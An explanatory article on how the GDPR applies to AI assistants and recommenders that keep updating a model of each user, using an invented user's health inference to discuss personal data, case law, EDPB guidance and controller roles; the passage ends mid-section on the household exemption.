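# Applying the GDPR to AI systems that keep updating a model of a person

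## What is a continuously updated model of a person, and what does the GDPR require?

A continuously updated model of a person is a stored representation of one individual that a computer system consults when it deals with that individual and revises afterwards. Chat assistants with memory keep one, as do companion chatbots, the recommender systems behind video and shopping sites, and the "digital twins" that engineers build to simulate a patient or a customer. Such a representation is called a user model, whatever its technical form. In the European Union, the main law on information about people is the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which is older than all of today's chat assistants. People disagree about how well it can govern a record that changes with every conversation.

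Hanneke, an invented user, is 43, lives in Utrecht and does the accounts for a housing association. In March she starts using a chat assistant with memory and soon asks for advice about waking at four every morning. In April she asks for help wording an email to Joost, a colleague who keeps taking credit for her work. In June she asks whether coffee interferes with levothyroxine, a common thyroid medicine, without mentioning who is taking it. Over the summer she asks about tiredness a few times and drafts two more emails to Joost. By September the assistant has recorded in its memory that she probably has an underactive thyroid, although she never said so. When she then asks for help planning a work trip, the assistant proposes late starts and a hotel near a pharmacy.

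That line is an inference, a statement about a person that the system derived and the person did not supply. No employee wrote it and no doctor's letter supports it. It may well be right, but it may also be wrong, because the tablets could be her mother's.

### The update loop

Hanneke's assistant got from a question about coffee to a hotel near a pharmacy by running one cycle many times over.

The cycle starts with capture. The system takes in what Hanneke types, and it can also take in much that she doesn't type. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, custom instructions, stored files and content from connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a longer list, which includes location, call and message logs from the mobile apps, and the Search or YouTube history of people who use those services with Gemini.

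The next step is extraction or inference, in which a language model reads the captured text and picks out what looks useful for later. "Wakes at four most nights" is extraction, because it restates Hanneke's own words, whereas "probably has an underactive thyroid" is inference, because it goes beyond them. Users seldom ask for either. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, who had used their GDPR right of access to get the data and then donated it. The researchers searched the users' messages for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that", and found an explicit request behind only 84 entries, or 4%. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unasked. A word search will miss some oddly phrased requests, but it would have to miss a great many for requested entries to be common. In conversations that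 produced any memory, about one message in eleven triggered an entry.

Dash and colleagues judged 84% of those entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. About half contained some psychological insight into the person, such as a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the participants. These percentages are rough because a language model did most of the labelling, and its labels for the legal categories matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. The data also come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory, which wrote discrete entries during the chat.

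The system stores the result somewhere that outlasts the conversation. Anthropic's help page for its assistant Claude, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, explains that deleting a conversation does not remove the memory entries that came from it. ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way. If Hanneke deleted the June chat about coffee, the note from June would stay until she deleted that too.

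The system then merges new material with old. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, was a list of notes that went out of date. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes its replacement, a background process that reviews many conversations and rewrites the whole memory over time. In OpenAI's example, the memory includes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July, and after the trip the process changes it to say that the user went there in July 2026. Hanneke's illness most likely enters the model during merging. None of her conversations contains it, but the system infers it by combining her bad sleep in March, her medicine in June and her tiredness in August. A background process can do this on a day when she hasn't opened the app.

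Retrieval happens when she next asks for something. The system looks for stored material relevant to the request and adds it to the language model's input. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does this only when the context is likely to improve a response.

The system then acts, usually by replying. It may also search the web, and ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to word the query. A search for hotels near a pharmacy would leave a faint hint of the thyroid inference in someone else's logs. Assistants also increasingly carry out whole tasks. In Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user asks Claude's task-running tool to draft an update for her manager, and the tool takes from memory who the manager is and how she likes updates written.

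The system then captures whatever Hanneke does next. Suppose she replies to the travel plan, "Good idea, I'm useless in the mornings." The system may treat her answer as further evidence of a thyroid problem, although its suggestion prompted the answer. The system's output can also become new data. For example, Google counts the chat summaries and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates among the information it collects. In this way, a wrong guess made in June can gain a fair amount of support by Christmas.

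### What the system stores

All of this is separate from the shared model, the general AI model that serves every user. Its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, are the same for Hanneke as for anyone else. The system adds the personal information when it answers her, usually by placing text about her before her question.

The separation is not complete, though. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves the setting "Improve the model for everyone" on, and Google trains its models on saved Gemini activity. Traces of Hanneke's conversations could then end up in the shared weights, where nobody can look them up by name.

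The user model can take several technical forms, and one product often combines a few of them. The simplest is a saved set of short notes in plain language. ChatGPT's older memory is a list of such notes. Claude keeps topics as short files that the user can open and edit.

With searchable chat history, the system keeps full transcripts instead of notes and searches them when a question calls for it, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The thyroid inference need not be stored anywhere between conversations, because the language model can produce it afresh each time a search retrieves both the March and June chats.

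A rewritten summary is a text about the person that the system replaces at intervals. An older version of Claude's memory, which a few organisations still use, writes a new summary every 24 hours. ChatGPT's current memory also uses a continually updated summary, and the settings page shows a high-level version that may leave things out.

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a text, an item or a person, so that similar ones lie close together. Assistants use embeddings as an index to text. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a paper on forgetting in AI agents, describes the usual arrangement, in which the system encodes each memory as a long vector and then searches for the stored vectors nearest to that of the new question. Recommender systems also represent the person as a vector. If Hanneke has the vector *u* and a video has the vector *v*, the system can score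 the match as *u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … and show her the videos with the highest scores. When she watches a video about insomnia to the end, training moves *u* slightly towards that video's vector. Videos about thyroid disease may rise in her list even though no coordinate of *u* is labelled "thyroid".

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train for one user or task and add to a shared model. Suppose one layer of the shared model multiplies its input by a table *W* of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million. The adapter leaves *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), so the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. Only the roughly 65,000 numbers in *B* and *A* are specific to Hanneke. Training sets them from her past conversations and spreads the facts in those conversations across all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google describe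 their assistants' memory in terms of text, summaries and search, so per-user adapters are probably rare in consumer products, though it is hard to be sure. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists model parameters among the forms that memory can take and notes that companies do not publish the details of how they build it.

The most ambitious form of continuously updated model is the simulation behind a digital twin. *MyDigitalTwin* (Nativi, Craglia and Sciullo, 2022), a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines personal digital twins as digital representations of natural people. In 2022, industry already used them widely, for example to model the behaviour of individual customers, and they were also established in medicine. The report adds that the organisations that build a twin generally own and control the information needed to replicate the person.

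Unlike a memory, a twin lets somebody simulate what happens next. Saracco (2022), in *Personal Digital Twins*, an e-book for the engineers' association IEEE, lists three parts of a twin: a model, "shadowing" (which keeps the model in step with the real thing) and a thread, or record of events. Neurotwin, an EU-funded project that began in January 2021, shows how they fit together. The researchers set out to replicate the electrical activity of a generic brain, then that of a particular patient with Alzheimer's disease. They planned to test electrical stimulation on the replica before giving it to the patient, and then follow what happened in the real brain. Most twins cover one narrow aspect of a person, and Saracco expected a twin of the whole person to take a few decades.

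The same fact about Hanneke looks very different from one form to the next.

| Form | What her June question might leave behind | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | One line: "Asked about levothyroxine and coffee" | Yes |
| Searchable chat history | The whole exchange, word for word | Yes |
| Rewritten summary | Half a sentence, such as "often tired, probably thyroid-related" | Yes, but its origin may be hard to trace |
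| Embedding of the person | A small shift in a few hundred numbers | No |
| Adapter | A small change across tens of thousands of weights | No |
| Digital twin | A new value for a hormone level, and different forecasts | In part |

### Which assistants have memory

Nearly all the well-known AI chatbots use memory to keep an updated model of each user. Jarin and colleagues, who audited five commercial products in June and July 2026, name ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok, Mistral's assistant and the companion chatbot Replika. Memory is on by default in all of them except Mistral's.

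That list does not distinguish between regions, and the European settings are the ones that matter for the GDPR. heise online's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* and The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* both report that Google turned the feature on by default for Europeans. The heise online article adds that users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) at first got a limited version. OpenAI was more careful, at least for a while. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings longer term memory feature to free ChatGPT users* (2025) reports that when free accounts got memory of recent chats in June 2025, European users saw a prompt before it started, while elsewhere it came on automatically for anyone who already had memory enabled. OpenAI's current help page says only that features vary by plan and region.

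Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans, but it does not store topics such as health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. If this works as described, Claude would not store information about Hanneke's thyroid until she agreed. Researchers have begun to test how reliably these controls work.

### The GDPR in outline

The GDPR has applied across the European Economic Area since May 2018. It also applies to companies elsewhere that offer services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there, so it covers an American company's assistant on Hanneke's phone in Utrecht.

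Its central term is personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *AI Meets the GDPR* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, explains that this covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, in any format, and that it still applies when a company replaces names with code numbers, if someone could reasonably work out who is who. Because the definition is so broad, some scholars have nicknamed the GDPR the "law of everything". The sentence about Hanneke's thyroid is plainly personal data even if it is false, but it takes more argument to show that the row of numbers in her embedding is too.

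Processing means almost anything done with personal data, including collecting, storing, altering, consulting, combining and erasing it, so every step of the update loop is processing. The data subject is the person the data is about. Hanneke and Joost are both data subjects, even though Joost has never opened the app.

The controller is whoever decides why and how the processing happens, and it has most of the duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud storage firm does. *AI Meets the GDPR* stresses that these roles depend on who actually makes the decisions, regardless of what a contract calls the parties. For a consumer assistant, the obvious controller is the company that runs it.

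Article 5 sets out the principles that all processing must satisfy. Lawyers usually count seven:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller needs a legal ground, must treat people fairly and must tell them what it is doing.
- Purpose limitation: the controller collects data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and does not go on to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes.
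- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purposes need.
- Accuracy: the data must be correct and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take every reasonable step to erase or correct wrong data without delay.
- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes need it.
- Integrity and confidentiality: the controller must protect the data against unauthorised access, loss and damage.
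- Accountability: the controller is responsible for complying with all of the above and must be able to prove that it does.

Article 6 lists six possible legal grounds: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party where the person's own interests do not override them. An assistant's developer will mostly rely on consent, contract or legitimate interests. Article 9 also forbids processing special category data, which covers health, religion, political opinions, ethnicity, sexuality and a few other subjects, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Hanneke's assistant's move from sleep to illness matters so much because information about illness is health data.

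Data subjects also have rights they can use directly. Hanneke can ask for a copy of her data and information about how the company uses them. She can have wrong data corrected and, in certain situations, have data erased or their use restricted. She can take some of her data to another service, object to processing based on legitimate interests, and refuse to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. The controller normally has one month to answer a request.

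National data protection authorities enforce these rules, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Hanneke would complain to the Dutch authority. If a company has its main European establishment in another member state, that state's authority leads the case. Many large American technology firms have their main establishment in Ireland. The authorities meet in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues common guidance and settles disputes among them. The guidance is not legally binding, but companies and courts take it seriously. The Court of Justice of the European Union makes the final decision on what the GDPR means when national courts refer questions to it.

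### The difficulty

Much of the GDPR depends on the moment when data is collected. Article 13 requires the controller, when it obtains data from people, to tell them its purposes, its legal ground, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. This suits a bank that asks for a customer's income on a form, because the form limits the bank to collecting income and not information about illness, and the bank can say beforehand how it will use the figure.

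A user model has no predefined fields. In March, Hanneke's assistant could not have told her that it would infer something about her thyroid, because nothing in its design called for that inference. Nor could it have told her that the inference would help to choose a hotel. Both became clear only once the system was running. The company could have announced a purpose broad enough to cover whatever happened, such as "to personalise your experience". But minimisation and storage limitation both limit data to what the purpose requires, and they restrict little under a purpose that broad, because almost anything about Hanneke might help to personalise something.

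The GDPR still applies to these systems. *AI Meets the GDPR* points out that its drafters deliberately kept the rules open-ended so that they would survive changes in technology. The text also allows for processing that changes after it starts. A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must tell people beforehand, and one whose processing becomes riskier must review its risk assessment. But these duties depend on someone at the company noticing the change, which might not happen when a background process combines three old conversations into a diagnosis overnight.

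The principles are also in tension when the data keep changing. Accuracy requires continued observation, because the system can only learn that the trip to Singapore is over, or that Hanneke now sleeps well, if it keeps collecting information about where she is and how she sleeps. But minimisation and storage limitation restrict how much it may collect and how long it may keep it. Gu and colleagues, writing from an engineering perspective, say that keeping everything conflicts with both minimisation and the right to erasure. They also argue that stale and trivial entries make an agent's answers worse, so deleting them can improve the product as well as help it comply with the law.

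That reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Article 5 does not rank its principles, and it lets a controller either correct or erase an inaccurate entry. Erasing the line about Hanneke's thyroid would satisfy both accuracy and minimisation, while correcting it would mean finding out more about her health. OpenAI describes memory as "central to making ChatGPT more useful", which suggests that companies will usually prefer to correct entries.

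## Is the model of a person itself personal data?

A company has to correct or erase the line about Hanneke's thyroid only if that line is personal data. Nearly every other duty in the GDPR has the same condition, so almost none of these duties would apply to a part of a user model that fell outside the definition in Article 4. The definition requires information that relates to a person and some way of telling who that person is. The thyroid note meets it easily. It is harder to show that an embedding or an adapter does, and Europe's data protection authorities have openly disagreed about whether the weights of shared models are personal data.

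### What counts as information about someone

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) reads "any information" very broadly. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional exam and asked for his marked script. The Irish Data Protection Commissioner refused to help him, arguing that an exam script contains no personal data. The CJEU (2017) held that Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments on them were both information about Nowak. In its press release, the CJEU explained that "any information" includes subjective information "in the form of opinions and assessments".

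The thyroid note is a lot like an examiner's comment, because the system recorded an assessment of Hanneke based on something she wrote. The note is still personal data if it is wrong, since the right to have wrong data corrected would otherwise be useless.

Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft released for consultation in July, gives examples of each. A medical record relates to the patient by its content. The value of a house relates to the owner by its purpose when a tax office uses it to work out the owner's bill. Location data from taxis may be used only to plan better routes, but they also show when each driver takes a break, so they relate to the drivers by their effect.

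Even if the levothyroxine belongs to Hanneke's mother, the note "Asked about levothyroxine and coffee" relates to Hanneke by content, because it describes something she did, and by purpose, because the assistant uses it to choose her hotel.

The person must also be identified or identifiable, which does not require a name. According to the EDPB, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that they can be treated differently. In one of its examples, a camera shows a street with several people in black suits and several people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit walking a dog. The suit and the dog together identify that person among the people on the street.

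This makes it hard for the operator of a user model to argue that the model is anonymous. Personalisation means treating people differently, so a useful user model must be able to tell Hanneke from the other users. Leaving out her name does not help the operator's argument. The EDPB describes an advertising firm that receives only codes derived from people's device settings, and uses the codes to follow people across websites and choose their adverts. Those people are identifiable to the firm, although it never learns who they are. A video site that profiles a visitor who hasn't logged in is in much the same position.

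### Data that identify someone for one holder only

Data can be personal even if its holder needs someone else's help to identify the person. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, sued the German state because its websites kept visitors' IP addresses. These were dynamic addresses, which change from one connection to the next, and only the visitor's internet provider knew whose they were. The CJEU held in 2016 that such an address could be personal data for the website's operator if the operator had a legal way to get the visitor identified, for instance through the authorities after a cyberattack. The Court excluded means of identification that the law prohibits, or that would take so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification is in reality insignificant.

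The CJEU returned to the subject in September 2025 in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*). The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had put the Spanish bank Banco Popular through resolution, a procedure in which it wrote down or converted investors' holdings and transferred the bank's shares to a buyer. The Board then asked the former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It received 23,822 comments from 2,855 participants and sent 1,104 of them to the consultancy Deloitte. Each comment carried a random code, and only the Board could link the codes to names. Some participants complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the EU's General Court annulled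 its decision.

The higher court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. Its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025), gives three findings. First, the comments related to the people who wrote them, because an opinion expresses a person's thinking and so is closely linked to that person. Second, pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, do not count as personal data "in all cases and for every person". Third, the Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on what the Board knew when it collected the comments, regardless of what Deloitte could work out later. The case arose under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, which the courts interpret in the same way as the GDPR.

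Whether the comments were personal data for Deloitte therefore depended on what Deloitte itself could do. Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that they would be personal data in its hands if it could get the key, or could identify who wrote them by cross-checking with other information. The campaign group EDRi reads the judgment more narrowly in *When data relate to us*, which says that pseudonymised data are still personal data because re-identification is possible. That is right for whoever holds the key, but as a general rule it is hard to reconcile with the Court's second finding.

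The judgment could matter for user models because companies often pay other firms to store data. Suppose the assistant's developer keeps Hanneke's embeddings with an outside database company, under a random code. The database company might say it holds only anonymous numbers. The EDPB's draft rejects this argument because it treats data that are personal for the controller as also personal for any processor, meaning a firm that handles data on the controller's behalf. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls this striking because *EDPS v SRB* itself concerned data sent to a processor, although the Court could not take that into account.

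The test would be different for an independent laboratory that received the same embeddings for its own research, because whether they were personal data would depend on the laboratory's own means of identifying people. It might still struggle to show that the data were anonymous. A few hundred precise numbers about one person will almost certainly be unique to that person, and the EDPB warns that detailed records with many values are the easiest to re-identify. The Council of the EU's proposed article on pseudonymisation could again change what counts as personal data.

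### From a saved sentence to an adapter

Saved entries, chat transcripts and rewritten summaries are clearly personal data under Article 4, because they are readable statements filed under Hanneke's account. A system with searchable history may never store the thyroid inference, but the transcripts are personal data the whole time, and the inference becomes personal data whenever the system generates it. Whether the inference is also health data is a separate question.

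An embedding is a less obvious case of personal data because nobody can read "tired" or "thyroid" in any of its coordinates, but the definition does not require that anyone can. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which deals with AI models, states that information may relate to a person even when a technical encoding hides the connection. The video site also uses the vector *u* only to choose what Hanneke sees. The 2026 draft treats data that clearly serve to evaluate or influence a specific individual as a simple case that needs no detailed anonymity test.

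For harder cases, the EDPB proposes a comparison. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D*′ a copy without one person's records, and *A* the process that turns a dataset into the thing being examined. Someone tries to draw a conclusion about that person from *A*(*D*) and from *A*(*D*′). If the conclusion follows equally well from both, it rests on knowledge about people in general. If it follows only from *A*(*D*), and could affect the person's rights or interests, then *A*(*D*) relates to that person.

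On the video site, *D* is everyone's viewing history and *A* is the training that produces the vectors. Without Hanneke's history, *u* would not exist or would have the default value the site gives newcomers, and the site would not predict that she will watch a video about insomnia. So *u* relates to Hanneke. The vector *v* of a video with a million viewers would hardly change if she had never watched it, so nobody can learn anything about her from *v*. They might learn something about her from the vector of a video that only she and two other people had watched.

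The adapter is even more clearly personal data. Its numbers come from training on Hanneke's conversations. The EDPB wrote that a model built to provide personal data about the people in its training set cannot be anonymous, and its example is a generative model fine-tuned on one person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. An adapter that reproduces an assistant's information about one user is hard to distinguish from that model.

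These are still inferences from general principles. The Court's cases were about exam scripts, IP addresses and written comments, and a company could argue that model weights are different, though it would probably lose if the case concerned an adapter for a single user. A digital twin of a particular person is a simpler case. Neurotwin's replica of a generic brain is not personal data just because it describes a brain, but the version researchers fit to one patient is about that patient in the same way as a medical file.

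### The dispute over shared models

If Hanneke leaves the training setting on, some trace of her conversations may also end up in the shared model. Are that model's weights personal data?

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the data protection authority of the German city-state of Hamburg concluded that a language model is not itself personal data. Its argument starts with tokens, the fragments into which software cuts text before a language model processes it. Most tokens are shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts the model's weights to reflect which fragments tend to occur together. After "Mü", "ller" is more likely than "he", which would make *Mühe*, the German word for effort. The weights do not contain the full name as a unit, and the authority regards the link between "Mü" and "ller" as a fact about the German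 language that reveals nothing about a woman called Mia Müller.

The paper then compares tokens with data that the Court had treated as personal, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. All of these pointed to a particular person or to something belonging to that person. The authority finds no such targeted association in tokens or in the numerical relations between them.

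Researchers have got language models to repeat training data, including personal details. The Hamburg DPA replies that output matching someone's details may be a coincidence, and that checking requires the training data, which developers rarely publish. It also says that the attacks take expertise and money and might be illegal in Germany, so they may not count under *Breyer* as means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. On this view, a company can keep a language model on its server without processing any personal data, and nobody can demand access to the weights or have their data erased from them. Denmark's authority had reached a similar view in 2023, when it compared a model to a statistical report.

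The argument about tokens is the weakest part of this. An ordinary text file also consists of characters that mean nothing individually, and nobody thinks that makes a letter about Mia Müller anonymous. The argument about aggregation is better, because training merges a vast number of texts and keeps no record of which text changed which weight. Unlike encrypted text, the training data can't be restored in full with a key. A small firm that downloads a model therefore can't find out whose data the weights might contain, and if the weights counted as personal data, the firm would owe duties to people it has no means of finding. Mia Müller would gain little from those duties. She is harmed when a chatbot gives out false information about her, and Hamburg accepts that she can demand access, correction and, where it applies, erasure for a system's inputs and outputs.

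The Irish authority asked the EDPB to settle the matter in September 2024, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB answered that December that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous". Personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the developer never intended it. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract personal data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used to train it.

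Authorities are to judge case by case whether a model is personal data. They should look at where the training data came from, what the developer filtered out, whether it used methods such as differential privacy (which adds calibrated noise so that no single record has much influence), and how well the model resisted known attacks. A model that anyone can download may need tougher tests than one that only a company's staff can access. If the developer can't document its claim that the model isn't personal data, an authority may conclude that it has breached the accountability principle.

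The EDPB's approach is strong because it applies the GDPR's own test, which is whether someone could identify a person by means reasonably likely to be used, whatever the data's internal format. If a chatbot regularly told strangers where Mia Müller lives, the harm to her would be much the same even if the model had assembled the address from fragments. The approach also covers accidental disclosure, where Hamburg's point about effort mostly doesn't apply because no attack is needed. However, the EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant", and no developer can run a separate test for each of the many millions of people in its training data.

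Other views fall in between. *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, holds that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the output. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that another German regional authority accepted in October 2024 that a person may be identifiable from data in numerical form.

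The July 2026 draft supports the case-by-case approach and makes it more precise. The EDPB mentions attacks that extract data from supposedly anonymous AI models and accepts that prompting a model can yield specific conclusions about an individual. It also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, which weakens Hamburg's argument from disproportionate effort because that argument relied on 2024 costs. Data can become personal again if the likelihood of identification rises, so a finding that a model is anonymous may not last.

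But the draft does not treat everything a model has learned as personal data. "Green is a popular colour" stays anonymous even if someone infers from it that Connor likes green, although that inference is personal data about Connor. Similarly, a shared model may contain the general knowledge that doctors prescribe levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. When the assistant applies this knowledge to Hanneke's messages, it produces personal data about her, but the general knowledge in the weights still does not relate to her. The weights would be a problem only if they had retained something from her own chats.

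Comparing *A*(*D*) and *A*(*D*′) for a shared model would require retraining it without Hanneke's data, which is far too expensive to do for each person. Under the draft, if neither this comparison nor tracing the inference is possible, the developer may instead show that the statement could have come from general knowledge.

### How strongly models link people with facts

In *What Should LLMs Forget?*, Staufer (2025) tested what open models have retained about individuals. Staufer built the test sentences from Wikidata, the public database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes. The full set has more than 5,000 sentence templates for 243 kinds of fact, from occupation to blood type. The experiment used five of those kinds: occupation, language, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. It covered 15 models, with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, and 200 people, half with a large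 presence on the web and half with a small one.

For each person and fact, the test put the true answer up against 100 false ones in a sentence such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris". Write *L*(*h*, *v*) for the negative log-likelihood of the sentence with the name *h* and the answer *v*, a number that falls as the model makes the sentence more probable. A plain ranking by *L* would reward guesses, because a French-sounding name makes Paris more probable for anybody. Staufer therefore compared the real name with scrambled versions of it, *h*′, such as "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". The published formula also includes a generic "this person", but with the weighting that Staufer chose this term cancels out and leaves

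score(*h*, *v*) = average of *L*(*h*′, *v*) − *L*(*h*, *v*).

The score is high when an answer is much more probable after the real name than after near-copies of that name. A model counts as having learned the fact if the true answer scores highest. Random ranking would put the true answer first about 1% of the time.

Each fact came in 11 wordings. A strict count requires the model to link the person and the fact consistently across them. On that count, LLaMA 3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, scored 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the lesser-known people. On a lenient count, which requires only one successful wording, it scored above 80% for the well-known people on all five kinds of fact. Staufer suggests that the lenient count may be the one that matters legally, because someone who wants the information can rephrase the question. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA scored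 lower than the 8B model for the lesser-known people, at 18.7%, though for well-known people the links that larger models had learned were generally stronger.

These results are hard to reconcile with Hamburg's statement that training removes references to specific individuals. Weights that make the right birthplace stand out for one name, and not for similar names, hold some information about that person. But this doesn't show that the models fail the EDPB's test for everyone. In one example in the 2026 draft, an analyst infers the salaries of a firm's employees, gets one right and can't tell which. The EDPB does not count that as identification. A stranger who gets correct answers from a model about a fifth of the time, and can't tell which ones are correct, is in nearly the same position.

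The study also differs from Hanneke's case. Even the lesser-known people in it have Wikidata entries, and many of the facts were probably on several web pages, whereas her question about coffee appears in one private conversation. The models in the study are much smaller and older than those behind today's assistants.

### Why a user model is easier to classify

The dispute matters much less for the user model than for the shared one. The Hamburg DPA's argument depends on there being no targeted association between the stored numbers and a person, but a user's account creates one. When Hanneke opens the app, the system has to find her memory, vector or adapter among those of all other users, so the company always knows which numbers are hers. The Hamburg DPA itself writes that a controller must respect people's rights when an AI system processes personal data in its outputs or database queries.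 A company could accept everything in the Hamburg paper and still have to give Hanneke a copy of her saved memories.

The disagreement does affect her if the developer has trained a shared model on her chats. She could delete her whole account, and the two authorities would still disagree about whether the company held anything about her. The EDPB's answer seems better because it follows the wording of the law and can take account of new evidence, but the board's opinions do not bind the courts.

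| Form | Is it personal data? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saved entries, chat history and rewritten summaries | Settled: yes | They are statements about a known account holder, and *Nowak* covers assessments as well as facts |
| What the assistant writes about Hanneke | Settled: yes | Hamburg and the EDPB agree that the GDPR covers outputs about people |
| Digital twin of a particular patient | Settled: yes | It describes that patient and guides treatment |
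| Embedding of Hanneke, held by the service | Likely yes | It comes from her behaviour and decides what she sees |
| The same embedding, held by an independent recipient without the key | Depends on the recipient | *EDPS v SRB* looks at whether that recipient could identify her |
| Adapter trained on her chats | Likely yes | It would not exist without her data, and it resembles the EDPB's voice example |
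| Traces of her chats in shared weights | Disputed | Hamburg says no, while the EDPB asks how likely it is that someone could obtain the data |

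## Who is responsible for the model, and what of the other people in it?

Since the model of Hanneke is personal data, someone must be responsible for it. Several parties help to make it. Hanneke types the messages, and the provider's software turns them into a profile. If she connects her email account, the email service supplies more data, and if her employer had bought the assistant for its staff, the employer would have a say too. Each party's duties under the GDPR depend on what it decides about the processing. The model also includes Joost, the colleague she complains about, although he has no part in these decisions.

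### Who decides why and how

Parties that decide together why and how to process data are joint controllers. Under the EDPB's guidance, a processor may choose practical details, such as which database software to use. Whoever decides which data to process, whom the data are about, how long to process them and who may see them is a controller.

The provider is almost certainly the controller of Hanneke's memory, including whatever it contains about Joost, because it decided what its software would look for in her chats, when it would rewrite the summary and what it would retrieve. The provider could argue that it merely stores notes for Hanneke, as a cloud storage firm does, and that she is in charge because she can edit the notes or switch memory off. But Dash and colleagues found that users request very few memory entries, and someone who never asked for an entry, and may not know it exists,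 has hardly determined its purpose.

The roles change if the housing association buys a business version and has its staff use it for tenants' accounts. The association then decides what the assistant is for and whose data go into it, so it is the controller, and the provider is normally its processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them and allows the provider to act only on the association's documented instructions. If the provider used the staff's memory files to develop its own products without such an instruction, it would become a controller for that use, while the association would remain the controller for the use of the same files in Hanneke's work on the accounts.

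This arrangement assumes that the association knows what it is instructing the provider to do. But the association may only have ticked a box marked "memory", while the provider designed all the processing that this turns on. The Council of Europe, a 46-member organisation separate from the EU, acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) that it may be complex to work out who is controller, joint controller or processor in a system with many layers. Under the draft, a business that deploys someone else's model is responsible for it according to its role and how much it influences the processing. The draft adds that many such businesses can't fully see how the supplier adapted the model after training.

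AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and web browsers, add more layers but take on none of the responsibility. The trade publication PPC Land (2026) quotes a later version of the draft, under which calling a system an agent "should neither displace nor dilute or alter" the roles of controllers and processors.

Two CJEU judgments are relevant to the connected email account. In 2018 the Court held that a German education company was a joint controller with Facebook for the visitor statistics of its Facebook page. The company had chosen which kinds of visitor the statistics covered, although it saw only anonymous totals. The Court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a controller, which helps Hanneke. In 2019 it held that Fashion ID, an online clothes shop whose website included Facebook's "Like" button, was jointly responsible for collecting visitors'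 data and passing them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. The button sent the data even if visitors never clicked it.

By the same reasoning, the email service is the controller for running Hanneke's mailbox, and the assistant's provider is the controller for what the assistant reads, infers and remembers. If the two companies designed the connection together for their mutual benefit, they may be joint controllers of the transfer between them. If the email service only opens the mailbox because Hanneke told it to, they are more likely to be separate controllers, each responsible for its own part. Where one company runs both services, as Google does with Gmail and Gemini, it is responsible for both.

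If the companies are joint controllers, they must agree who does what, but Hanneke can exercise her rights against either of them. If they are separate controllers, she has to work out which company holds the copy she objects to.

### Private use and models that stay on the phone

Hanneke herself probably has no obligations to Joost under the GDPR, because Article 2 excludes what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Recital 18, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, gives correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking as examples.

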